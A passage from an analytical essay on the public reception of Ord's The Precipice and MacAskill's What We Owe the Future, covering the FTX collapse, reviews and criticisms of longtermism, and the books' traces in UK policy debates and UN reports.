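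Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation had launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill ran the fund, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Aschenbrenner had also worked on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and Ramakrishnan helped with writing around its launch.

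The EA Forum puts the fund's total giving at around $100 million, while Lawfare, in a review of a book on Bankman-Fried, gives $160 million for 2022, including $33 million for groups connected to MacAskill. Neither account shows that FTX paid for the book's publicity, and Torres, who had reason to mention it if it had, named Moskovitz as the source of the money. But MacAskill, who had spent August explaining how to do good with money, now had to explain his association with Bankman-Fried, who was accused of stealing it from others.

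The whole Future Fund team resigned, as Vice's *OK WTF Is Longtermism* reported. The article described longtermism as the ideology that had led to the collapse and MacAskill as its public face. Such articles would have been the first explanation of longtermism for readers who had missed the podcasts and profiles. They made longtermism better known but less liked, which would make it harder to gain members if people join only movements they think well of.

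The charge that longtermism caused the fraud goes well beyond the facts. Bankman-Fried did talk about earning as much as possible for longtermist causes, and someone who believes enormous future benefits are at stake may find it easier to excuse taking other people's money. MacAskill replied that the movement had for years emphasised honesty and respect for ordinary moral rules, and that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". Financial fraud is also common among people with no interest in the far future. Still, MacAskill admitted that he had not heeded concerns that people could misuse his moral ideas.

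The reputation the campaign had built made the fall worse. Journalists had written about Bankman-Fried's old car and shared apartment much as they had about MacAskill's frugality and donations. It then emerged that Bankman-Fried had been living in a $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas. Readers who felt the press had fooled them about Bankman-Fried had some reason to doubt what they had read about MacAskill.

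Some supporters thought the movement should have done more publicity before the collapse, with more spokespeople. One argued that MacAskill and Ord represented only one of several groups within effective altruism and did not need to be the public face of them all. Reporters would have had other people to call, and fewer readers might have equated effective altruism with longtermism and with MacAskill. More spokespeople could not have hidden the movement's connection with Bankman-Fried, who had been one of its biggest donors and best-known members.

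The questions continued long after the book's launch. On 2 November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and money laundering, and the New Statesman (2023) asked how much MacAskill had known and whether his "big idea" was fundamentally flawed. The movement continued to distribute the two books. Open Philanthropy was paying for student groups' copies of *What We Owe the Future* four months after the bankruptcy, and in March 2024, the month Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison, it funded another round of student essays on *The Precipice*.

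## Press reviews and political criticism

Most newspaper reviews of the two books appeared before FTX collapsed, so the reviewers weren't judging longtermism by Bankman-Fried's conduct. They mostly praised *The Precipice* and disagreed sharply about *What We Owe the Future*. Philosophers such as Setiya and Plant argued about whether future people count, while political critics asked what powerful people who believed these books might neglect or excuse.

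### The Precipice in the newspapers

The first British reviews of *The Precipice* came out within days of its publication. The Evening Standard called it "startling and rigorous". In The Spectator, Tom Chivers praised Ord for anticipating and answering objections. He found Ord's love for humanity infectious, along with his horror at its narrow escapes. One of those escapes was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when leaders put the chance of nuclear war at 10 to 50 per cent.

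Bryan Appleyard's review in The Sunday Times was more mixed. He thought the writing often thrilling and the analysis of the science exemplary, but he was sceptical of some of the moral philosophy and doubted that a book could turn humanity away from its self-destructive habits. The science is the most solid part of the book, but it is strongest on asteroids, volcanoes, the climate and nuclear winter, which contribute very little to Ord's one-in-six total. Newspaper reviewers did not have the space to examine the risks that make up most of that total, but bloggers such as Fodor and Aird did so later.

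The pandemic made *The Precipice* look prophetic. In April 2020 a reviewer in The New Yorker wrote that it seemed "made for the present moment", but found the passages on why humanity deserves saving even more arresting than those on disasters. Timing can't explain all the praise, since the three British reviews appeared between 5 and 8 March, before Britain's first lockdown. The book was also easier to like than *What We Owe the Future*, because a reader can enjoy the accounts of near misses and agree that governments should spend more on safety without taking a view on whether creating happy people is good.

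### A divided verdict on What We Owe the Future

Trade reviewers liked MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Publishers Weekly praised its combination of technology, science and politics and called it urgent. In a 2022 review, Shelf Awareness found that the quantity of information could be overwhelming, but that at other moments the book was "as clear as an epiphany". The reviewer also liked MacAskill's comparison of humanity to a teenager who might accidentally kill herself in the next few months or live for a thousand years.

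Newspaper reviewers disagreed about What We Owe the Future. On 25 August 2022, Oliver Burkeman wrote in The Guardian that it was the most inspiring book on ethical living he had ever read. A day later, Barton Swaim wrote in The Wall Street Journal that MacAskill owed readers an apology for his truisms, strained analogies and complex discussions that led nowhere. Burkeman was praising the book's power to make people want to live differently, while Swaim wanted its arguments to reach less obvious conclusions.

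Other hostile reviewers shared Swaim's complaint about truisms. AIER, a free-market research institute, said that nobody could quibble in the abstract with MacAskill's call to act as trustees for later generations. From the left, The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* dismissed much of his advice as platitudes, including his hope that promoting the Golden Rule would have good effects indefinitely. MacAskill had chosen mild premises so that most readers could accept them, but this left him open to charges of saying nothing new and of hiding something much stranger.

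Reviewers disagreed about what MacAskill was recommending. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. The New Republic took this as advice to entrench the right values and complained that he does not say whose values he means. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, the philosopher Joshua Stein took it as advice to keep values open to change, because our descendants will probably know better than we do. Stein's reading is closer to the book, which treats value lock-in as one of the greatest dangers. But MacAskill also wants people to spread certain moral principles, as the abolitionists did, so it is fair to ask who decides which values to promote and which to leave open.

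The philosopher Julian Baggini, reviewing *What We Owe the Future* for the Literary Review, was more sympathetic. His summary in *Save the children's children* is that thinking about the long-term future takes audacity, but people should also be modest about how much they can know, plan and change. MacAskill had pointed out that if 99 per cent of humanity died, 80 million people would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but with modern knowledge. Baggini wondered if humanity would therefore be fine in the long run, and said it was the coming century that worried him. MacAskill could reply that this resilience doesn't help against extinction or a permanent dictatorship, though he wouldn't dispute the worry about the coming century, when he thinks those dangers are most pressing.

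The New Republic also argued that MacAskill's heroes would have had no patience with him. He keeps an engraving of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who fought slavery with theatrical protests, and he admires the suffragettes, some of whom smashed shop windows and set fires. Yet he advises readers to choose careers carefully, donate, vote, and talk to people they know without being aggressive. The last point is about not alienating friends and family, so it is hardly a rejection of protest. Still, most of what he suggests is work that powerful institutions would welcome, whereas the people he admires made such institutions uncomfortable.

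The same reviewer objected that MacAskill wants economic growth to continue but ignores research on its physical limits. The review cites the geologist Simon Michaux, who estimated that replacing fossil fuels would take 940 million tonnes of nickel, or 400 years of mining at the current rate. The estimate doesn't show that growth must stop, because mines can expand and manufacturers can switch to other materials. But since MacAskill considers stagnation one of the main threats to civilisation, he should explain why resource limits will not cause it.

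### The mild doctrine and the strong one

Émile P. Torres accuses MacAskill of presenting the public with a milder doctrine than the one he believes, and the history of the word "longtermism" partly supports this. When MacAskill proposed the term in October 2017, he defined it as the view that the value of our actions depends most on how they affect the very long-run future. This is roughly what he now calls strong longtermism. In a 2019 EA Forum post, he suggested using "longtermism" alone for a weaker view that is particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well.

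MacAskill explained the change by saying that most people, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the weaker view attractive, whereas even supporters of the stronger view admitted it was unintuitive. If the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted on that belief, he wrote, "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve". Torres quotes these reasons accurately and concludes that MacAskill chose the weak definition essentially for marketing.

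Torres leaves out another reason MacAskill gave for preferring a modest doctrine. MacAskill observed that environmentalists say protecting nature is important, not that it always matters most, and that feminists say the same about women's rights. The only philosophies he could think of that claimed to know the most important thing were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, and he did not want longtermism to resemble them. This reason is substantive, although modesty is also good publicity.

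Torres adds that MacAskill was most "sympathetic" to the strong view and thought it "probably right". Neither phrase is in the main text of the 2019 post, but MacAskill's sympathies were public, since he and Greaves later published a paper defending strong longtermism. The New Republic is less accurate when it claims that he explicitly wanted to offer the public the weaker view as "a kind of gateway drug". He says almost the opposite in the post, where he writes that he would be largely satisfied if the public accepted the weaker view and went no further.

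The book is also mild in its claim about how much future people matter. In 2019, MacAskill proposed a definition on which they matter "just as much, morally" as people alive today, and he defended this wording against readers who found it too strong. Grace Clover (2022), reviewing *What We Owe the Future* for the Intergenerational Justice Review, quotes him as claiming only that future people "matter significantly". The two statements are compatible because MacAskill had always allowed people to give extra weight to their own children or society. He could believe that everyone is equally valuable without asking readers to treat everyone equally.

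Which version someone accepts makes a practical difference. Someone who holds the weak view might divide a donation between malaria nets and pandemic prevention, while someone who holds the strong view and only wants to do the most good would need a special reason to buy any nets. Readers persuaded by the weak view may end up giving money to organisations that set their priorities by the strong one. According to The New Republic, MacAskill explains the difference in an appendix. He should have told readers in the main text how far he sympathised with the strong view.

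Even the strong view is narrower than some critics suggest. Greaves and MacAskill first defend it for an imaginary philanthropist, Shivani, who wants to spend $10,000 in the way that would most improve the world, and then extend the argument to other decisions. The New Republic describes longtermism as the belief that our highest duty is to improve the odds that our distant descendants will survive and colonise the Virgo supercluster of galaxies, a summary that very few readers of either book would recognise.

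Effective altruists also disagreed among themselves. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, an essay addressed to them, asked whether they saw strong longtermism as an open philosophical question or as a sign of belonging to the movement. Its author suspected that most people on both sides really held a position in between, but later added that several commenters had openly embraced the view the essay criticised.

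### Digital minds and the straw man

Torres's other evidence of concealment is that the book says almost nothing about digital people, conscious beings who would live inside computer simulations. Greaves and MacAskill had mentioned that the Milky Way might hold 10⁴⁵ of them. According to Torres, digital minds appear in the book only as a possible replacement for human workers, including researchers. When a Reddit user asked MacAskill about the omission, he answered that he had really wanted to discuss it but "ended up just not having space". Torres guesses that MacAskill feared the subject would sound too strange.

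Lack of space is not a very convincing reason for the omission, since the book has room for several pages of small human figures. But Torres exaggerates how much the omission hides. The paper's argument works even if humanity never leaves the Earth, so digital people make the numbers larger but aren't essential to the conclusion. The publicity was also open about the far future. NPR's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022) introduced the book on its publication day by mentioning life on other planets and ways to stop the sun from burning up the Earth.

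In that interview, which mentioned Torres's criticisms, MacAskill complained that critics were "attacking a straw man", as Torres quotes him. The complaint is fair when a critic says the book asserts a duty to fill the universe with simulated people, but less fair when the critic is discussing longtermism as a whole, because MacAskill, Bostrom and others had published arguments about digital minds.

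Quotations from that wider literature need care. Torres often cites Bostrom's remark that a catastrophe from which humanity recovers would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". An effective altruist replied that Bostrom was distinguishing recoverable disasters from permanent ones, and that Torres had left out the next line. Avital Balwit, a researcher at FHI, also published a critique of Torres's arguments. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted her entire text with rebuttals inserted and noted that Balwit was defending her boss. That connection is a reason to read her defence carefully, but it doesn't show that she was wrong.

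Some critics attacked the version of longtermism that MacAskill actually published. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* calls the radical doctrine extremely dangerous but concentrates on the moderate one. It objects to MacAskill's assumption that "more of a good thing is better", and that we should therefore produce as much of anything valuable as possible. The objection applies to the book's hopes for a very large future civilisation but not to most of its practical advice, since a person can want to prevent a plague or a dictatorship without wanting to maximise anything.

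Torres had made another objection that fits Ord's book better than MacAskill's. According to *Remarks about longtermism*, Torres argued that longtermists use a flawed analogy between humanity and an individual person to move from harmless premises to the extreme doctrine that nothing matters more than fulfilling our species' potential. Ord uses this analogy when he describes humanity as young, reckless and in need of virtues. He also writes that safeguarding the future could well be our most important duty, which is closer to strong longtermism than anything in MacAskill's definition. Although Ord was open about this, newspaper reviewers in 2020 hardly objected.

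### What happens to present problems

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, raised a related objection in October 2021, ten months before MacAskill's book appeared. He warned that viewing current problems through the lens of existential risk "can shrink those problems to almost nothing" and could justify almost anything that improved humanity's chances of surviving long enough to spread beyond the Earth.

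Torres quoted this warning in the Salon article without the sentence before it, but included that sentence when quoting Singer again in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It shows that Singer was discussing the danger of making extinction risk humanity's "overriding concern", so he was warning against strong longtermism, not the weaker view in *What We Owe the Future*.

The danger he describes is real. In his 2013 thesis, Nick Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries contribute more to innovation. Crary reports in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that Beckstead later added a note to this passage, in which he denies that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and says that public health should generally give priority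 to worse-off countries. She replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. Neither Ord nor MacAskill repeats Beckstead's claim in his book, but it follows naturally if long-run effects outweigh everything else.

MacAskill replies that he asks for more concern for the future without claiming that it outweighs all other concerns, and that he rejects the idea that good ends justify any means. These replies defend the book better than they defend strong longtermism, because they add limits that do not follow from the calculation itself. Someone who accepts the calculation but not the limits can still conclude that present problems matter little by comparison.

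Singer preferred to help people escape poverty and get an education. He argued that if this is a decisive moment in history, doing so is about as likely to help as almost anything else, and if it isn't, the work is still worthwhile. MacAskill also tells readers to favour "robustly good actions", so he and Singer differ mainly about which actions qualify. Singer's "almost anything else" seems too strong, because sending more children to school does little to detect an engineered virus, at least within the next few decades. If such a virus is anywhere near as likely as Ord believes, targeted work has a better chance of helping, but on Fodor's estimate Singer's choice looks better.

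### Fifteen degrees of warming

The criticism that bears most directly on MacAskill's text concerns climate change. He writes that it is hard to see how even 7 to 10°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. His best guess is that farming would remain possible with 15°C of warming, because in most regions the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops".

Torres sent these passages to climate researchers for the Bulletin article. Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter called the claim about 15 degrees of warming "complete nonsense" and said that even 3 degrees would cause serious problems for farming and settlement. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations at Cambridge, said that 10 degrees would expose billions of people to lethal heat and force billions to move. He added that being able to farm in some parts of the world would not prevent a collapse.

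One of Torres's readers objected more precisely that temperatures of about 45 to 47°C kill crops, but about 30 to 34°C at flowering time can destroy almost the entire harvest. MacAskill's sentence about lethal limits could therefore be true and still be very misleading, since wheat can survive the heat without producing grain.

His broader claim is easier to defend, because he says only that warming would not *directly* cause collapse. Kemp is considering the combined effects of hunger, disease, migration and conflict. They therefore disagree partly about indirect effects, as Ord and researchers at Kemp's centre in Cambridge did. But general readers are unlikely to notice how much the word "directly" limits the claim.

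MacAskill thanked 30 climate scientists in What We Owe the Future. Torres wrote to all but two, and none of the 20 who replied had advised him on these claims. MacAskill told the Bulletin that a member of his team had asked the experts specific questions without mentioning the book, and that he would never claim they agreed with everything in it. His account explains why they were surprised to be thanked, but it doesn't support the book's sentence about crops.

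Critics have also misreported the passage. Crary writes that MacAskill's "best guess" was that some human beings would survive 15 degrees of warming. MacAskill actually guessed that global agriculture would still be possible, which is a bolder claim and easier to attack.

### Institutions and injustice

Crary says her argument applies equally to weak and strong longtermism, so MacAskill can't answer it by pointing to his modest definition. She argues that longtermists try to judge the world from no particular standpoint, adding up well-being across continents and centuries, and that anyone who does this will miss injustices that only make sense in light of their history. To understand why climate change hurts some peoples much more than others, for example, one has to know who took their land, who grew rich from fossil fuels, and which institutions maintain these inequalities.

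Crary finds this blindness in both books. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which could leave the present economic system in place. MacAskill calls it a "colossal injustice" that warming may do the worst damage to poor tropical countries that did the least to cause it. Crary complains that he treats this as a future possibility, when people are already dying, and that he then moves on. She adds that environmental and anti-racist movements were working for a liveable future long before anyone coined the word "longtermism".

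MacAskill says that solving climate change requires "systemic change", and that companies like Shell need to go out of business. The philosopher Regina Rini took this passage as a sign that he was not a corporate shill. Crary calls it empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective charities. Crary dismisses it too quickly, since some of those charities lobby for new laws, and a campaign that closes an oil company changes the system even if donors pay for it. But she is right that he doesn't explain who would resist such changes or how to defeat those opponents.

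Effective altruists reply more generally that nothing in principle prevents them from judging a protest movement by its results, or from using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory to do it. Crary, who attributes this reply to Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, answers that effective altruists' impartial standpoint makes this impossible. MacAskill's book is evidence against her, since its main historical example is the campaign against slavery. But abolition is easy to recognise as a success two centuries later. MacAskill's test of significance, persistence and contingency is much less useful for deciding which of today's protesters to join, because nobody yet knows which will win or how long their victories will last.

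Crary also asks why the environment ranks so far below AI if environmental damage can cause wars and so make other disasters more likely. Ord did consider such indirect effects, and even counting them, he thought climate change added at most a tenth as much risk as unaligned AI, though Crary may reject his numbers. Her suggestion that longtermists favour AI because it suits the tools they already have is speculation about their motives, like Torres's claim that Ord chose his one-in-six estimate to attract donors.

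Her other criticisms concern the movement more than the books. She argues that longtermism appeals to billionaires because it leaves the source of their wealth unexamined and presents them as able to save the world. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, the editor Nathan Robinson makes a similar point. Effective altruists used to encourage people to work on Wall Street and give away their salaries, but a government could raise far more by taxing everyone who works there. A person's contribution to winning such a tax is hard to measure, so a movement that favors measurable results tends to neglect that kind of work.

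### Who gets to decide

Critics on the right and left disliked the idea of a few clever people planning everyone's future. In its review of *What We Owe the Future*, the conservative magazine Chronicles mocked MacAskill for asking readers to let experts decide what is best. Crary objected that tax exemptions let large charities spend money that voters could otherwise have controlled, and that hardly anyone can hold these charities to account. The same criticism applies to most private foundations, but it has more force here because longtermist donors fund both the projects and much of the research on which projects matter.

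In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at FHI, and Kemp wrote *Democratizing Risk*, a paper criticising what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, found most clearly in Bostrom's work. Cremer says that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She also says that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication and privately told her and Kemp that criticising the movement's central figures might cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She found that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

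This is Cremer's account, and the paper did come out. But a young researcher could worry about criticising the people who fund her field even without an explicit threat. Most of Ord's one-in-six figure comes from judgment, so it matters whether the people best placed to challenge it feel free to do so.

Cremer later took her concerns to MacAskill but, according to The New Yorker, felt that he listened perfunctorily and did nothing. She wrote afterwards that talking to him was like talking to "the PR shopfront", and that he showed little curiosity about her ideas for curbing hero-worship and making decisions more robust. Torres sees the same concern with image in the Centre for Effective Altruism's guidance, which tells members to be gracious towards people who disagree and flags critical articles so that leaders can decide whether to respond, though most organisations with a press office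 do something similar.

MacAskill answers some critics and ignores others, which is reasonable when a critic misquotes him. He praised Setiya and Lifland, who dispute his axioms and probabilities but are willing to argue in those terms. Crary and Cremer ask who should choose the terms, and an author can't answer that question by showing that someone else misrepresented his argument.

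## How far the ideas reached governments and the United Nations

Ord and MacAskill both hoped to influence governments, because only governments can sign treaties, license laboratories or stop companies from racing to build dangerous machines. Some officials have certainly come across Ord's work, but it is much harder to show that any of them acted differently because of it. A phrase from his book in a speech is weak evidence, because a speechwriter can easily borrow one. An official document that treats the end of humanity as something to plan for is better evidence, though a government can publish one and then do nothing. Crediting Ord with a decision requires some reason to think the government would have decided differently without him.

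### Two ministers' speeches

On 22 September 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, compared humanity to a teenager in a speech to the UN General Assembly (Johnson, 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). He said that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans have existed for about 200,000. If the million years were an 80-year life, he said, humanity would be 16, and would know roughly how to drive and how to unlock the drinks cabinet. He then quoted Ord, whom he introduced as an Oxford philosopher, as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

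Johnson did not mention *The Precipice*, but he built his speech around a comparison that is central to the book, that of humanity to a reckless young person. He ended by hoping that COP26, the climate conference in Glasgow that November, would be humanity's sixteenth birthday.

The speech was about climate change, and the UK Government had announced it as a call for climate action. Johnson mentioned Covid-19 as an example of gloomy scientists being proved right, and AI only as a way to produce more food. He therefore applied Ord's image to a danger that Ord considers a hundred times smaller than unaligned AI.

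The policies in the speech did not come from Ord either. Johnson asked other countries for commitments on coal, cars, trees and money for poorer nations. He had pledged Britain's own £11.6 billion in 2019, before *The Precipice* came out. The speech shows that Johnson or someone who worked for him knew of Ord and liked an image he used, but not that Ord changed what the government did.

Ten weeks earlier, Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, had given a less famous speech that came closer to Ord's concerns. In *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021* (Mordaunt, 2021), she asked the public for ideas on how the country could prepare for emergencies. She said that international work on existential risk was relatively new, and that the government needed to follow the work of bodies like "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" on humanity's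 prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters on an unprecedented scale.

She evidently meant FHI, where Ord worked. She did not name him or his book, but she used the concept of existential risk in roughly his sense and gave AI as her first example. But she promised only to follow and understand the research. The measures she announced included a centre for gathering data in a crisis, emergency alerts on mobile phones, and a forum for government, industry and voluntary groups. These are all useful in floods and power cuts, so people could support them without believing that humanity might end.

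Mordaunt had just called climate change "a truly existential risk for all of us". In everyday political language, "existential risk" means any very grave threat, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that a politician has absorbed Ord's argument. Her reference to FHI is better evidence because it shows that she or her staff knew where the technical concept came from.

### What Ord advised

Ord also advised officials directly. In June 2021, he and ten co-authors published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report with recommendations for the British government. *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), an Axios article about the recommendations, described Ord as leading the effort. The report came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, with help from FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

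Ord and Mercer's note on lead authors lists bodies that Ord has advised, including the UN, the World Health Organisation, the World Bank, the British Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. At least some of this advice came from his earlier work on global poverty and giving rather than his work on existential risk. Before *The Precipice* appeared, Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* reported that the World Health Organisation, Britain's aid department and the Prime Minister's Office had consulted him in connection with that earlier work.

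The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and planning in October 2020 and asked for written evidence that December. Ord told the committee in *Three lines of defence* that there was "very roughly" a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and attached the risk table from *The Precipice*. He warned that the figures were rough personal estimates and that other experts would differ.

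Ord's proposal followed a model common in industry, where the people who run an activity manage its risks, a central office supervises them, and an independent body checks the whole system. Eight units of two to six civil servants would work inside departments on dangers such as AI, biological weapons, extreme climate change and electricity grid failure. A Deputy National Security Adviser with a staff of ten would hold the departments to account. A National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent and able to raise its own money, would audit their work and advise them.

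Ord gave these bodies specific tasks. The defence unit would keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons and try to persuade other countries to do the same. The biological unit would press for companies to screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. The climate unit would plan for warming of more than six degrees, which Ord thought had about a 5 per cent chance. The foreign ministry might lead calls for a treaty on "the Risks to the Future of Humanity".

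The whole plan would cost £8.26 million a year, half for staff and half for first projects. Mordaunt put the cost of Covid-19 to the country at hundreds of billions of pounds. If another such disaster would cost £200 billion, the plan would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 0.004 percentage points (£8.26 million ÷ £200 billion). A minister could approve it on those grounds without having any opinion about future generations.

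In his risk table, Ord rates AI as more dangerous than climate change or biological threats, but his proposed AI unit would have cost about £260,000 a year to run, almost exactly as much as the climate unit and half as much as the biological one. He kept the AI unit small partly because he expected AI safety research and computing power to need separate funding. He may also have judged that a sceptical department would accept no more than three officials.

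Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in working for the new bodies. If the government had accepted, one small research community could have supplied the estimate of the danger, the plan for reducing it, some of the staff and part of the money. This would have been an example of the critics' complaint that a narrow group defines the risks. But Ord made the offer in evidence that Parliament published, so anyone could object to it, and elected ministers were free to turn it down.

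### The Lords report and the government's reply

The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) on 3 December, after receiving 99 pieces of written evidence and hearing from 85 witnesses. It agreed with Ord that the government was too secretive and short-sighted, and neglected unlikely disasters with very bad consequences. Several of its recommendations resembled his, as the table shows. The last column comes from the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022).

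| Ord's proposal | The Lords' recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks | A Government Chief Risk Officer | To consider further, after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 inquiry |
| An independent institute to audit and advise | An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience | The same |
| A change in how the Treasury discounts future benefits | A spending target for resilience, with criticism of the Treasury's discounting | Agreement in principle, with more work to follow |
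| More officials working on biological security | A renewed Biological Security Strategy | Accepted, with the work already under way |

These similarities don't show that the committee took its ideas from Ord. When it argued for the new office, it cited the nuclear industry's Tim Stone, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the former minister Oliver Letwin and the engineer Brian Collins. It gave the new post the same title Axios had used in June, but chief risk officers are common in large companies. Ord presented his plan as industry's best practice, so he and the committee may both have borrowed from business.

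Ord's colleagues left clearer traces. The committee quoted Cassidy Nelson, one of his co-authors on *Future Proof*, on how quickly the technology for making biological weapons was progressing. It also quoted another co-author, Piers Millett, who said that senior policymakers had met warnings of a disease that could kill millions with "incredulity". Millett told the committee that carrying out the existing biosecurity strategy would close many of the gaps, and the committee recommended renewing the strategy and putting it into practice. (The MacAskill it cites on disaster funding is Kristen MacAskill, an engineering lecturer at Cambridge, not the author of *What We Owe the Future*.)

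The committee also criticised the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential list of major dangers, for looking only two years ahead. If Ord's one-in-six risk is spread evenly over a century, the chance of catastrophe in any two years is only about 1 in 300, and a danger from machines that nobody has built yet might not appear in the assessment at all. People with no connection to longtermism made the same criticism. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

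The committee and Ord also meant different things by extreme risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* defined existential risk almost as Bostrom does, covering extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The committee defined extreme risks as events that would cause widespread damage and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Its definition mentions significant loss of life but not extinction, and its examples include the Icelandic volcano that grounded European flights in 2010.

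This difference matters because the committee's main answer to danger was resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. It wanted the government to rely less on forecasting particular disasters and more on being ready for anything. That is sensible advice for floods, cyberattacks and most pandemics, and it would also help against existential risk if a prepared society could keep a bad disaster from becoming a permanent collapse. But recovery is impossible after extinction, and may be impossible for a country that has lost control to its own machines. Ord had told the committee that Britain would, by definition, be unable to recover from even one existential catastrophe. People have to foresee such threats individually and prevent them.

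The government replied in March 2022. It accepted many of the recommendations, deferred others and rejected two. It also said it had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews of the pandemic and through reports such as one from the National Audit Office. The dates partly support this claim, though the government had an obvious motive to make it. When *Future Proof* came out in June 2021, the Future of Humanity Institute quoted Ord's co-author Angus Mercer as saying that the government had already committed to a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review, so neither *Future Proof* nor the Lords report can have produced those commitments. Ord's earlier lobbying may have contributed, but the government doesn't credit him in its reply.

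The appointment closest to his proposal was a head of the risk management profession, based in the Treasury. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* said in April 2022 that the Treasury was making the appointment. But this official's job was to improve skills and cooperation across the civil service, not to be accountable for the country's readiness for extreme risks. According to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, a parliamentary committee later complained that nobody in government had an overall view of the risks that affected several departments.

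### At the United Nations

At the UN, Ord reached readers mainly through the Human Development Report, a regular publication on living standards and inequality. The 2020 edition contained a seven-page piece by him on existential risk and protecting humanity's long-term potential, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord said he had often used these reports when he worked on global poverty, and was glad to connect existential risk with human development. The next edition carried a second essay by Ord (2022), *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*

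These essays put Ord's vocabulary, including "existential security", into a major UN publication. The editors invited him back, so they presumably found his ideas worth discussing. But the essays appeared under his own name in a report on a much broader subject, and they did not commit the UN or its members to anything. They are weaker evidence of official acceptance than a resolution would be, though they gave the concept more space than either British speech did.

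Ord's proposals for the UN went a good deal further. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer urged Britain to help develop light structures through which UN members could deal with extreme risks. Britain could begin with like-minded countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, and work towards a formal treaty backed by Security Council resolutions. They also wanted chief risk officers from around the world to meet every year and compare their assessments. This plan assumed that most countries would have such an officer, though Britain had not yet decided whether it wanted one.

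The UN was concerned about future people long before the term "longtermism" was coined. Its 1945 Charter opens with a determination to save "succeeding generations" from war. In 1987 a UN commission defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. UN declarations about future generations therefore don't by themselves show that longtermists have influenced the organisation.

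Ord acknowledged that the UN already did a lot of work on individual dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons, but thought it had done less on existential risk as a whole, including how to achieve lasting security from all such risks. A UN text that grouped nuclear war, engineered disease and AI together because humanity might never recover from them would be better evidence of his influence, or at least the field's, than one that expressed concern for our grandchildren.

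### The pandemic

Covid-19 explains most of the official interest in extreme risks in 2020 and 2021. The Lords committee began work during the pandemic. In PoliticsHome's *Covid is a harsh reminder that we must start planning*, the committee's chairman called the disease "a wake-up call for us all". In his foreword to the UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), a review of security and foreign policy, Johnson wrote that Covid-19 had been a reminder that tests of national resilience can take many forms. Mordaunt began her speech with the failures of preparation that the pandemic had exposed.

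Ord told the Lords that Covid-19 had given the government an excellent opportunity to reform, and Mercer called it a "once-in-a-generation" chance. Ord and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience saw grounds for optimism in the government's "new-found attention" to extreme risks, but said the country now needed a concrete plan.

The pandemic doesn't fully explain why officials also considered other risks. A government that has just failed to cope with one virus might be expected to prepare for the next virus and leave AI alone. Ord's evidence to the Lords included a paper by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon that warned against preparing "to fight the last war", and a few months later Mordaunt said that Britain must not simply prepare to fight "the last battle" again. She could have taken the idea from the paper or from people in defence, where Hilton and Baylon themselves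 said the problem was familiar. She was speaking at a defence research institute, where everyone would have known the saying.

It seems likely that the pandemic made officials want advice on rare disasters, and that longtermists helped supply it because they had been working on such disasters for years. This kind of influence is real, but it depends on a crisis outside the advisers' control and may fade as people forget the crisis. Hilton and Baylon warned that preparation tends to rise after a disaster and then fall.

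### Other institutes and other books

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge also supplied such advice. Its co-founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, sat on the Lords committee and helped write the committee's report. Des Browne, one of the centre's research affiliates, was also a member. Two of the centre's staff gave oral evidence, on biosecurity and on technological risk, and its researchers sent a joint written submission. Ord's involvement was limited to writing to the committee.

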